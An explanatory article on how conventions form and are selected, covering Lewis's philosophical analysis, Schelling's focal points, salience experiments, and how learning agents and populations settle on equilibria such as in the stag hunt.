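# Designer influence on the conventions that learning agents adopt

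## What is a convention, and why can there be more than one?

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people or agents follow because others do, when a different pattern could also have worked. Drivers in Britain and Japan keep to the left and drivers in the United States keep to the right, and neither side is better as long as everyone on the road uses the same one. Greetings, currencies and the meanings of words work in much the same way, as do some habits of computer programs that learn together by trial and error. Two warehouse robots that often meet in a narrow aisle could learn to pass on the left or on the right, and once both have the same habit, neither would do better by switching alone.

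The convention a group of learners adopts depends partly on chance and partly on the choices of whoever built them, or of outsiders who pay them, talk to them or slip other agents into the group. Work in several fields is relevant to how much these choices matter. Philosophers have studied what a convention is, economists and mathematicians have studied how populations settle into one, and computer scientists have studied how to build agents that must coordinate with partners. Most of the shared vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

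### Two restaurants

Two friends, A and B, want to have dinner together, and each has to pick a restaurant without talking to the other. They like Luigi's and Fabio's equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives this case the following payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
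| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A coordination game is a situation in which each participant does best by fitting their action to the others', and more than one combination of actions fits. The participants' actions don't have to be the same. Van Tiel and Geurts (2022), in *Conventions, coordination, and arbitrariness*, describe an example from Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes. If both parties rang back at once, neither got through. The residents came to solve this by having the original caller ring back while the other person waited, though the opposite rule would also have worked.

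A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both friends going to Luigi's is an equilibrium, because if A switched to Fabio's while B stayed at Luigi's, A's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Both going to Fabio's is another. In a third equilibrium, each friend chooses a restaurant by tossing a coin. Either restaurant then gives each friend an average payoff of ½, so neither can gain by changing strategy, but they miss each other half the time.

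A and B do equally well by meeting at either restaurant, so each should go wherever they expect the other to go. Lepore and Stone write in *David Lewis on Convention* that these expectations are decisive, but that the practical logic of the situation does not fix them. Economists have tried to find the answer by reasoning alone. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of equilibrium selection, which is the question of which of several equilibria the participants play, and why. For the two restaurants, their theory prescribes the coin toss. People often do much better than that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that something outside the payoff table must break the tie, either a feature of human psychology (Thomas Schelling's "focal points", options that stand out to everyone) or experience of earlier rounds.

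### Lewis's analysis

The American philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 book *Convention* on games of this kind, and his account is, according to *Convention for One*, arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis considered a population whose members face the same sort of situation again and again, and a regularity in how they act in it. Take driving on the right. On Lewis's analysis it is a convention if:

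- Everyone conforms to it. (Lewis later relaxed this to allow some exceptions.)
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. All drivers rank a clear road above a collision.
- Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. When the rest keep right, a driver wants to keep right herself and also wants the last straggler to keep right.
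- Some alternative regularity, incompatible with this one, would have had the same support. If all but one kept left, everyone would want that last driver to keep left too.

All of this must also be common knowledge in the population, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Lewis's conventions are a narrower class than equilibria. In an equilibrium, no one has a reason to change their own action. Lewis also requires that no one wish anyone else would change theirs. A convention is arbitrary because people could have followed a different regularity instead.

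Lewis's analysis doesn't require an agreement, so he could apply it to language, since people could hardly have negotiated their first words without already having some. But the analysis does seem to require learning. Lepore and Stone give the example of the waggle dance, which honeybees use to direct each other to nectar. Different species appear to dance differently, so evolution could have produced another code. But an individual bee may have little choice about the code it uses, so on their reading of Lewis the dance is not a convention. By that standard, a robot programmed to keep right has no convention either, though one that learned the habit from the robots around it comes much closer to having one.

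### Two objections

Lewis's conditions divide regularities into conventions and non-conventions, although he allowed that a population might satisfy them to a greater or lesser degree. Some later philosophers think that arbitrariness itself comes in degrees. Suppose the cooking at Fabio's improves until a dinner there is worth 100 to each friend, while a dinner at Luigi's is still worth 1. Meeting at either restaurant is still an equilibrium, but anyone explaining why the friends eat at Fabio's would now mention the food and hardly mention chance. Cailin O'Connor's *Measuring Conventionality* (2020) reports that Lewis answered such cases by denying that a "deficient" alternative is a real one, because a group could never reach common knowledge that everyone would conform to it. O'Connor responds by raising the value of a dinner at Fabio's from 1 to 100 in steps. It is hard to say at which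 step the choice stops being conventional, and more natural to conclude that it gradually becomes less arbitrary.

Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman had already proposed three scales on which conventions differ: how much a convention benefits those who follow it, how likely it is to emerge, and how well it withstands deviations once established. O'Connor concentrates on the likelihood of emergence and measures it with Shannon entropy, which is how much one learns on average from seeing the outcome of an uncertain process. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them. Two equally likely conventions give 1 bit, odds of 99 to 1 give about 0.08, and a certain outcome gives 0. In O'Connor's model of a population that imitates its more successful members, a convention with a payoff of 50 wins out over one with a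 payoff of 1 from 98% of the possible starting mixes, which gives an entropy of roughly 0.14 bits. The measure can also be applied to data. Across 402 languages, the usual order of subject, verb and object has an entropy of 1.57 bits, against 2.59 if all six orders were equally common.

The measured arbitrariness depends on the model used, as O'Connor acknowledges. Adding an unlikely third restaurant raises it a little, though the friends' situation has barely changed. Gasparri (2023), in *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness*, raises a different problem, which is that how likely a behaviour is to become a convention is separate from what the behaviour is like in itself. He imagines a group that almost certainly tries an obvious solution first, finds that it works badly, and moves on to a better one that lasts. The solution most likely to appear first was therefore not the one most likely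 to become the convention. Anyone who hopes to influence a group should not assume that an option will last because the group notices it.

Tyler Burge's 1975 objection concerns what the participants have to know. Burge imagined an isolated society with a single language, whose members believe as a matter of religion that no other language is possible. They do not know of any alternative, let alone have common knowledge of one, yet their language seems as conventional as any other. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, takes the example as a reason to drop the alternative from the analysis of linguistic meaning. Burge still required that an alternative exist, but not that the participants know of it. The society has its language by historical accident, and its members could have learned a different one with about the same effort and found it about as useful.

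Lewis's defenders reply that critics have overstated his demands. Van Tiel and Geurts point out that he defined common knowledge through *reasons* to believe, and a man can have reason to believe that his house is on fire without ever thinking it. This answers the objection that nobody could hold an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. It is a weaker answer to Burge's example of a society whose members arguably have no reason to suspect that other languages are possible, and who would deny it if asked. *Language Use Without Conventions* argues that even the weakest version of Lewis's condition fails once enough members of a population doubt or deny that their practice is a convention.

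Burge's version is much easier to apply to learning programs. Such a program may contain nothing that amounts to a belief about what its partners know, but a researcher can train it again from another starting point to find out whether it could have learned a different habit.

### The stag hunt

In the restaurant game the two meetings pay the same. Often one convention is better for everybody and still hard to reach. The standard example goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau: two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. With one common choice of payoffs, the first hunter's again coming first:

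| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches alone gets 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches alone gets 0 instead of 2.

Let *p* be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag earns 4*p* on average, and hunting hare earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Stag is the better choice when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. A hunter who is 60% sure that her partner will hunt stag should hunt hare, even though both would earn more if they hunted stag together.

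Game theorists call an equilibrium payoff dominant if it gives every participant at least as much as any other equilibrium, as hunting stag does here. They call it risk dominant if it is the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two options, the risk-dominant option is the one with the higher average payoff when the partner is equally likely to choose either. Stag then earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5, so hare is risk dominant. Neither criterion favors one of the two restaurants over the other.

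The threshold also determines which choice a whole population settles on if hunters meet at random and gradually take up whichever choice has been earning more. If 70% of them hunt stag at the start, stag earns 2.8 and hare 2.7, and stag hunting spreads until everyone does it. If 60% do, stag earns 2.4 and hare 2.6, and everyone ends up hunting hare. The set of starting points from which a learning process ends in a given equilibrium is that equilibrium's basin of attraction. Here, the basin for hare hunting covers two thirds of the possible starting points and the basin for stag hunting covers one third. On O'Connor's measure, the arbitrariness of this outcome is about 0.92 bits, close to that of a coin toss, even though the two equilibria have different payoffs.

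Lewis's definition fits the stag hunt badly. A hare hunter earns 3 beside a stag hunter and only 2 beside another hare hunter, so she does not want her partner to hunt hare too. Hare hunting therefore fails Lewis's condition that those who conform want any straggler to conform as well. Stag hunting then fails too, because Lewis requires a convention to have an alternative that could also have been a convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seumas Miller thought stag hunting could clearly be a convention and concluded that Lewis was wrong to require such an alternative. Both count as conventions in the looser sense of a regularity that agents follow because others do, where another could have served.

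### Who can influence the outcome

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each action, in each situation it can observe. In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself or with partners that are learning at the same time. If two such agents start the stag hunt by choosing at random, each faces a partner who hunts stag half the time. Each therefore earns more from hares at first, which tends to move both towards the worse equilibrium.

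A designer, meaning whoever sets up an agent's training, can influence which convention agents adopt in several ways. The designer can choose the learning rule, which determines how an agent changes its policy in response to experience. Changing the rewards moves the threshold at which stag becomes the better choice. If a hare hunter earns 2 whatever the partner does, stag is better whenever the probability *p* that the partner hunts stag is above 1/2. Training partners change what the agent experiences. With partners who hunt stag nine times in ten, stag earns an average of 3.6 and hare 2.9 under the original rewards. The designer can also supply training data, such as records of how others have played, and choose the options' labels. These names or marks don't affect payoffs but may make one option stand out.

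An outsider has no access to the agents' training set-up and can influence only what they encounter while they learn or play. A company can be the designer of its own agents and an outsider to everyone else's. An outsider can offer payments. For example, a bonus of 1 for every stag hunt lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/3. It can also send messages, though an announcement that everyone will hunt stag sways a hunter only if it leaves her more than two-thirds confident that her partner will do so. Finally, it can plant agents that keep to one convention whatever the others do. A population where 60% hunt stag will shift to hare. Adding one planted stag hunter for every four ordinary hunters raises the share of stag hunters to 68%, just enough to tip the rest towards stag.

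## How do people coordinate without talking?

The two friends cannot work out from the payoffs alone whether to go to Luigi's or Fabio's, but people in their position often meet anyway. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) that they manage it by looking for a focal point. Each goes to the place that stands out, because she thinks the other expects her to. Much of Schelling's evidence came from puzzles he gave to an informal sample of people.

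### Schelling's surveys

In one puzzle, two people who can't communicate each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same side. Thirty-six people chose heads and six chose tails, so two of them drawn at random would match about 75% of the time, compared with half the time for two people tossing coins. In another puzzle, two people have to meet in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. Most respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling recruited his respondents in New Haven, Connecticut, where trains to New York ran to Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might well have chosen a different place.

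*Focal Points* (Janssen, 1997) reports that when people had to match a partner on a positive whole number, about two-fifths wrote 1. People with nobody to match wrote many different numbers. Schelling's explanation was that there are too many plausible favourites, such as 3 and 7, to know which one a partner will choose, but only one number is the smallest.

Uniqueness also mattered when respondents imagined that they and a partner had parachuted into unfamiliar country with identical maps. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and would all have met. Four chose crossroads, each a different one. When Schelling drew a single crossroads and many houses, most people chose the crossroads. Two people who each pick one of three houses at random have only a one in three chance of meeting, even if houses are the most eye-catching things on the map.

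Which option stands out also depends on the person. Schelling thought that ordinary people lost in a circular area might go to its centre, but that only people who knew some mathematics would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. He thought imagination mattered more than deduction, writing that "Poets may do better than logicians at this game."

Schelling also thought that people were right to use such clues. Sugden points out in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* that Schelling wanted a theory of correct play to give advice that lets people do at least as well as they can without it. Harsanyi and Selten advise the two friends to toss a coin, which fails this test whenever the names or locations of the restaurants would have led them to the same restaurant more than half the time.

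### Picking and matching

Schelling's samples were small, and a popular answer can be popular for reasons that have nothing to do with coordination. If most people simply like roses, they will match on "rose" without trying. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated the two by putting the same questions to two groups. One group could answer however they liked. Members of the other learned that they each had a randomly chosen, anonymous partner in the room and that their objective was to give the same answer. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, gives these figures for four of the questions:

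| Asked to name | Most common answers when free to pick | Most common answers when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| A flower | Rose 35%, daffodil 14% | Rose 67%, daisy 13% |
| A colour | Blue 39%, red 33% | Red 59%, blue 28% |
| A year | 1971 8%, 1990 7%, 2000 7% | 1990 61%, 2000 11% |
| A positive number | 7 11%, 2 10% | 1 40%, 7 14% |

Mehta and colleagues measured agreement with a coordination index, which is the probability that two participants drawn at random give the same answer. If everyone chose at random from *n* options, the index would be 1/*n*. In a large group it is close to the sum of the squared shares of each answer. For colours, the two most common answers contribute 0.59² + 0.28², or about 0.43, among the matchers and about 0.26 among the pickers. The gap is much wider for years, where the index is at least 0.38 for the matchers and only a few hundredths for the pickers.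 Janssen reports higher values for matchers on some other questions, such as 0.80 for naming a car manufacturer.

The matchers also favoured some different answers from the pickers. Their most popular colour was red instead of blue, and they moved to the number 1, which fewer than 5% of the pickers had written.

It's easy to call a popular answer salient after the fact, so Mehta and colleagues proposed three selection rules in advance for a further set of ten games. The rules made predictions for eight of the games and picked out the most common answer in seven. But people coordinated almost as well in the two games where the rules predicted nothing, so they evidently had other rules that the researchers had not thought of.

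### What might the matchers be thinking?

The simplest explanation is that people say whatever comes to mind first (primary salience), and people who share a culture tend to think of the same things. This can't be the full explanation, because it predicts that matchers will answer like pickers, and they don't.

With secondary salience, a player expects her partner to say the first thing that comes to mind, and tries to guess what that will be. Level-k reasoning extends this idea to further steps. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the partner, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player to a level-1 partner, and so on. In a matching game, the best reply is to copy the partner's expected choice, so every player above level 0 chooses what she believes level-0 players favour. Economists group level-k with similar models as cognitive hierarchy theory.

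Secondary salience can explain why so many matchers chose "rose". It could also explain why they chose red, if they mistakenly thought it was the pickers' favourite colour. That would have been an easy mistake, since red was close to the actual favourite in popularity. The choice of the number 1 is harder to explain this way, since hardly any pickers wrote it.

Mehta and colleagues called a different approach Schelling salience. Players compare rules for choosing and adopt the one most likely to produce a match if both follow it. "Write the smallest number" is a good rule of this kind even if nobody likes the number 1. The theory of team reasoning offers a reason for acting this way. A team reasoner works out which rule would be best for the pair and then does her part, whereas a player who reasons as an individual works out what she should do given what her partner will probably do.

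Philosophers have disagreed about whether choosing the salient option is rational. Lewis thought that people might choose it as a last resort, or expect each other to do so, or expect each other to expect it. Margaret Gilbert objected in 1989 that standing out gives nobody a reason to choose an option. A player has reason to choose it only if her partner will, and her partner is in the same position, so salience alone gives neither of them a reason. Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, argues that expectations about expectations defeat the salience-based predictions they were supposed to support. A player who would choose the salient option only as a last resort no longer needs to once she has worked out what her partner expects, because she then has a better basis for choosing.

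Geurts replies that Gilbert's standard of rationality is too strict. People know that their own reasoning and their partners' reasoning are limited, and it is sensible to take that into account. This seems to explain a level-1 player's choice, since she needs only some evidence about what unreflective people pick.

Team reasoning avoids the regress in another way, but it still requires the players to agree on which rules to consider. Janssen gives the example of two people trying to meet at one of two London railway stations, St Pancras or Marylebone, where meeting is worth 5 to each and missing is worth 0. One of them is coming from Leicester, which has more trains to St Pancras, so St Pancras is the salient station. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that they see their choice as either seeking the salient station or ignoring salience and tossing a coin. If both seek the salient station,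 each gets 5, and any other combination gives an average of 2.5, so seeking salience is clearly best. Gilbert pointed out that they could also both seek the station that is not salient, which is worth 5 as well. With only two stations, identifying the salient one also identifies the other, so the players again have two equally good ways to coordinate.

### Amsterdam and Nottingham

The rival explanations predict different behaviour when the odd one out in a list is not the option people naturally pick. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested these predictions by giving people lists under three conditions. Pickers chose whatever they liked, guessers tried to guess what a picker had chosen, and coordinators tried to match each other. If coordinators use secondary salience, they should choose much as guessers do. If they use team reasoning, they should choose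 the odd one out, even though guessers rarely name it.

Two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, produced different results. One Amsterdam list consisted of Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Mannheim, the only city that isn't a capital, was chosen by 17% of the guessers and 44% of the coordinators, as team reasoning predicts. A Nottingham list also had one city that isn't a capital, Calais, alongside Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. But Calais did not serve as a focal point, and 51% of the guessers and 61% of the coordinators chose Paris.

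Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people reason differently in different contexts. They were impressed that a large majority at each site had arrived at the same approach without discussion. The comparison doesn't show what made the sites differ, or whether Dutch and English people reason differently, because the lists differed as well as the participants. Half of the Nottingham guessers agreed on Paris, so coordinators there already had a strong favourite to choose.

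Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, take a less flattering view of people's skill. They gave students at the University of California, San Diego, lists of two American presidents and one Chinese city, and varied how famous the names were. Some students tried to guess another student's free choice and others tried to match a partner. A further group had to identify the item that was different from the others. Matching or guessing correctly earned $5 whichever item it was. The city's share of the choices was:

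| Options | Guessing a picker's choice | Trying to match | Looking for the different item |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Shanghai | 76% | 74% | 94% |

Tianjin was a good focal point when it appeared with two obscure presidents. When Lincoln and Washington replaced them, Tianjin lost most of its support, and people trying to match each other's choices split almost evenly between the two presidents. They matched hardly more often than if they had chosen at random, even though most people could identify Tianjin when asked to find the odd one out.

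Gneezy and Rottenstreich think that people reason as a team when nothing on the list is famous, but fall back on guessing favourites when something is. The Shanghai list with Lincoln and Washington doesn't fit that account neatly. Shanghai was both the different item and the guessers' most common answer, so either kind of reasoning should have favoured it, yet only 38% of the matchers chose it. Perhaps three famous names left people unsure what their partners would choose.

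Other tests also count against simple versions of level-k. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, used games that distinguish team reasoning from giving the best reply to a partner who chooses at random, and the results did not fit the best-reply account. Shaun Hargreaves Heap and colleagues compared games where both players want to match, games where both want to avoid a match, and hide-and-seek, where one wants to match and the other wants to avoid it. According to Wolff (2017), they found that level-k could not explain all three if the same options stood out in each. That condition may not hold, since people who are hiding may notice different things from people who are trying to meet. The economist Vincent Crawford disputed the finding in a published comment.

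Taken together, the experiments suggest that people both try to anticipate what their partners will find obvious and look for rules that single out one option. Which they do seems to depend a good deal on the other options on the list.

### Ten blocks

A rule helps only if the partner can see what it refers to. Suppose two people win a prize if they choose the same one of ten wooden blocks. Nine are grey and one is red, and colour makes no difference to the prize. A partner who notices colour chooses the red block. A partner who doesn't notice picks blindly, and lands on the red one a tenth of the time. If *v* is the probability that the partner notices colour, choosing red succeeds with probability

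*v* + (1 − *v*)/10.

At *v* = 0.5, choosing red succeeds with probability 0.55. A blind pick succeeds with probability 0.1 whatever the partner does, so red is the better choice even if there is only a small chance that the partner has noticed it.

The formula comes from the British economist Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory. *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) explains the theory with an odd-shaped bottle instead of a red block. A player's frame is the set of features she has in mind, such as colour or shape, and she can aim only for options she can describe using those features. Someone who doesn't notice colour can't choose "the red one" or wonder whether her partner has noticed colour, because both would require her to think about colour. The theory also assumes that players who see several ways to coordinate will choose the one that is best for both.

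A rarer feature is usually harder to notice. Janssen gives Bacharach's example of ten blocks, two yellow and eight red, where one of the red blocks has a wavy grain. Everyone sees the colours, but a player sees the grain only with probability *v*. Players who see only the colours choose between the two yellow blocks and match half the time. A player who sees the grain could also choose a yellow block and match half the time. Or she could choose the wavy block, which succeeds only if her partner has seen the grain and chooses that block too. She should choose the wavy block only if *v* is above 1/2.

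In *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) tested the theory experimentally and confirmed most of its claims, including this trade-off between how rare a feature is and how likely the partner is to notice it. Janssen warns that the theory could explain almost any choice if researchers were free to infer *v* from the choices themselves, and notes that Bacharach and Bernasconi tried to estimate *v* from earlier experiments instead.

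Bacharach and Stahl showed that the players needn't be very rational. They assumed that a level-0 player picks at random among the descriptions she has noticed, and then at random among the blocks that fit. If she notices colour, and there are one red block and nine grey ones, she chooses the red block half the time and any particular grey block only one time in eighteen. A level-1 player who thinks that her partner has an even chance of noticing colour then expects red to succeed with probability 0.30 and any given grey block with probability about 0.08. So dividing things into kinds is enough to give the odd one an advantage, and the advantage grows when players are slightly more thoughtful.

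### Labels and displays

Whoever paints the blocks can change how often people match without changing any payoff. Suppose each of two players notices colour with probability *v*, independently of the other. They always match if both notice, and match a tenth of the time otherwise. The pair therefore matches with probability *v*² + (1 − *v*²)/10, which is about 0.33 when *v* is 0.5 and about 0.83 when *v* is 0.9. Brighter paint or better lighting could thus more than double how often they match. Painting a different block red would lead players who notice colour to match on that block instead.

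The same person can also remove a focal point. If each of the ten blocks has its own colour, none is the odd one out, and players have to hope that one colour is a shared favourite, as red was for Mehta and colleagues' matchers. Gneezy and Rottenstreich handed out the names on index cards and had everyone shuffle them, so that nobody could coordinate on the first name in the list. Their results also suggest another method, which is to keep the odd item but surround it with famous names.

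Extra information can also change which answer stands out. Schelling asked people to imagine that they and a partner had to cover a joint tax bill of $25 without discussing it, when one earned $100 a year and the other $150. Most proposed to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. Without the incomes, this is the same problem as splitting a sum of money, where 36 of 40 people had chosen equal shares. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, the incomes no longer stood out, and most people went back to an equal split.

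*Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (2017) examined the rules people use to match each other's answers when they choose from a fixed list and when they can give any answer. If everyone had used the same rule, any of the rules it identified would have produced more matches with the fixed list. But people tended to use different rules in the two situations, so a designer can't assume that limiting the options will make matching easier.

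Coordinating without talking is easiest when the participants don't mind where they meet, since focal points often weaken when each side prefers a different option. It also depends on what the participants can perceive. For a robot whose cameras record only shape, *v* is 0 for colour. A robot that records colour still needs some tendency to choose the odd one out, which people have but a program may lack.

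Once two people have met successfully, they can also rely on precedent. Lewis treated precedent as a kind of salience, because the option that worked last time now differs from all the others. Janssen points out, however, that two strangers who have met at St Pancras could meet again either by both returning there or by both switching to Marylebone. People find it natural to repeat what worked, but a learning program does so only if its learning rule makes rewarded actions more likely.

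## Which convention does repeated learning lead to?

A convention can arise without anyone choosing it if agents meet repeatedly and adjust to what happens. Under the simplest rule, best-response learning, each agent takes the action that would earn the most against what the others have been doing. In the stag hunt, the whole group ends up hunting stag if more than two-thirds of them hunted stag at the start, and hunting hare otherwise.

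The starting point matters for modern programs too. Many learn by policy gradients, repeatedly making small changes to their policy in whichever direction seems to raise their reward. Earlier proofs show that such learners settle into a stable equilibrium once they are near one. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that this doesn't determine which equilibrium the learners will come near. The paper's learning rule, which takes account of how the partner is learning, made cooperative outcomes more likely in the stag hunt and similar games.

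### Rare errors

Real agents also make mistakes and try things out. Two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* showed that even very rare errors can make the starting mix irrelevant in the long run. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population in which the more successful strategy spreads while a few individuals switch at random. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose the best reply to what they know about earlier play, but their information is incomplete and they occasionally make mistakes. Young's players need only a little rationality and none of the common knowledge that Lewis required.

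If agents sometimes make errors, no convention lasts forever, because eventually enough agents will err at once to push the group past the threshold. Equilibria can still be compared by how much time the group spends in each. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the group spends there does not shrink to zero as errors become ever rarer.

Take ten agents who all respond, in each round, to the mix in the whole group in the round before. If everyone hunts hare and six agents switch to stag by mistake, only 60% are hunting stag, so everyone goes back to hare. Seven mistakes bring the share to 70%, and everyone switches to stag. If everyone hunts stag, the group recovers from three mistakes, which leave 70% hunting stag. Four mistakes leave 60%, and everyone switches to hare. Suppose each agent errs in 1% of rounds, independently of the others:

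| | Errors needed in one round | Chance in any round | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaving all-stag** | 4 | 2 in a million | 500,000 rounds |
| **Leaving all-hare** | 7 | 1.2 in a trillion | 860 billion rounds |

Over a long enough time, this group would hunt stag in only about one round in 1.7 million. Halving the error rate makes the wait to leave all-stag about 16 times as long and the wait to leave all-hare about 128 times as long, so the group spends an even larger share of its time hunting hare as errors become rarer. Everyone hunting hare is therefore the only stochastically stable equilibrium, though everyone would earn more if they all hunted stag.

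The number of errors needed to leave a convention depends on the threshold, which is above one half because hare is risk dominant. If a shared stag were worth 6 to each hunter instead of 4, the threshold would fall to two-fifths. Leaving all-hare would then take five errors and leaving all-stag would take seven, so rare errors would favour stag. A higher payoff helps a convention only if it makes the convention safe enough to try.

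The finding holds for several kinds of learner. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), Young proved that only risk-dominant equilibria are stochastically stable if the players' memory is long enough. The paper itself studies agents that learn from their own rewards. It finds that under one such learning rule, an equilibrium in a two-player, two-action game must be risk-dominant to be stochastically stable.

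Learning can lead to a different convention when agents care about risk as well as their average payoff. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that as learners become more risk-seeking, the stochastically stable equilibrium changes from the one with the better worst case (hare, in the stag hunt) to the payoff-dominant one (stag). If one equilibrium has the better worst case and is also payoff-dominant, it is stable whatever the learners' attitude to risk.

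*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a related experiment with two agents in a longer version of the stag hunt. A lone hare hunter earned 2 instead of 3, which puts the threshold at exactly one half, so neither option was safer against a partner who chose by coin toss. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned a joint total of about 60, while the most risk-averse learned to hunt hare and earned about 20. But the hare hunters lost little when a partner began to behave erratically.

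### Waiting for a switch

Nobody can wait 860 billion rounds, and larger groups would take even longer to switch. A hundred stag hunters would need 34 errors in one round to switch to hare, which would take more than 10⁴¹ rounds on average at an error rate of 1%. In practice, a group that started out hunting stag would hunt stag forever, whatever theory predicts about the long run.

The economist Glenn Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines what happens in a large population where anyone may meet anyone. But when agents interact with only a few neighbours, the forces that favour the risk-dominant equilibrium may work quickly enough to matter.

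Suppose the hundred hunters stand in a ring, and each responds only to the two beside her. A hunter with a stag hunter on one side and a hare hunter on the other sees stag hunted half the time, which is below the threshold, so she hunts hare. If two neighbours in an all-stag ring both hunt hare by mistake, each has a hare hunter beside her and keeps hunting hare, and the hunters on either side of the pair switch to hare too. The block grows by two in every round and fills the ring in 49 rounds. With an error rate of 1%, some pair of neighbours will make this joint mistake about once in a hundred rounds. Two neighbours who hunt stag by mistake in an all-hare ring go back to hare in the next round, because each still has a hare hunter on one side.

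The shape of the network affects how long history matters. Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, studied how an innovation spreads when people do better by adopting it together. It spreads slowly through well-connected networks, such as random ones, and fast through poorly connected ones that resemble a line or a grid. One might expect the opposite for a virus or a rumour, which needs only one contact to spread. A hunter changes her habit only when enough of her contacts have changed theirs, which happens more easily when she has few contacts.

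Neighbourhoods don't always favour the safer option, however. *Local Conventions* finds that only efficient strategies survive when players can choose which neighbourhood to live in. In the stag hunt, a few stag hunters who end up together in an empty neighbourhood earn 4 each, so hare hunters do better by moving there and hunting stag too. A designer may therefore affect which convention agents reach, without changing the rewards, by deciding whether they meet at random, stay beside fixed neighbours or choose their neighbourhood.

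### Equal payoffs

For the two restaurants, the threshold is exactly one half. If a group of ten always eats at Luigi's, six people must err at the same time before Fabio's becomes the better choice, and the same number must err to switch the group back. Rare errors therefore make neither restaurant more likely than the other. In the very long run, the group would spend half its time at each, but over any ordinary period, theory predicts only that it will settle on one by chance and stay there.

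*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes how a convention gets chosen as random symmetry breaking. At first nothing distinguishes the options, then some accident puts one ahead, and people reproduce it because of precedent. An individual can disrupt an established convention by departing from it, but replacing it takes collective action.

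*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013; first presented in 1996) gives a simple example with two artificial agents. Each agent can go left or right, and both earn 1 if they end up in the same place. Each counts how often the other has gone each way, starting both counts at one, and goes where it expects to find the other. If the counts are equal, it chooses at random.

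If both agents go left in the first round, each agent's count now favors left two to one, so both keep going left. If one goes left and the other right, each expects the other to repeat its move, so both switch sides and fail to coordinate again. The counts are then level, and both choose at random again. Half of all pairs coordinate in the first round, three-quarters by the third and about 97% by the ninth, and they settle on left as often as right.

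Boutilier was mainly interested in a harder version, in which the agents' moves sometimes fail and neither agent can see what the other tried to do. A series of failed moves can then lead a pair to abandon a convention that was working well. He proposed that agents rule out alternatives as evidence accumulates and stop learning once they have coordinated. This protects a convention from accidents, but presumably also makes the convention harder to replace with a better one.

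### From pairs to populations

Other early work looked at whole populations. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz had previously studied rules that a designer sets in advance, like traffic laws for robots. In *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997), they asked what happens when the designer can't do this because the agents' circumstances are unknown, keep changing or make good rules too hard to compute.

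Shoham and Tennenholtz studied agents that met at random and followed a rule called highest cumulative reward, under which an agent uses whichever action has earned it the most in total so far. The agent doesn't need to know the payoff table or see what its partners did. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the rule eventually leads everyone to a shared convention in a certain class of games. They also found a minimum time that any rule would need to reach a convention, partly because when agents meet by chance, the last few can take a long time to meet anyone.

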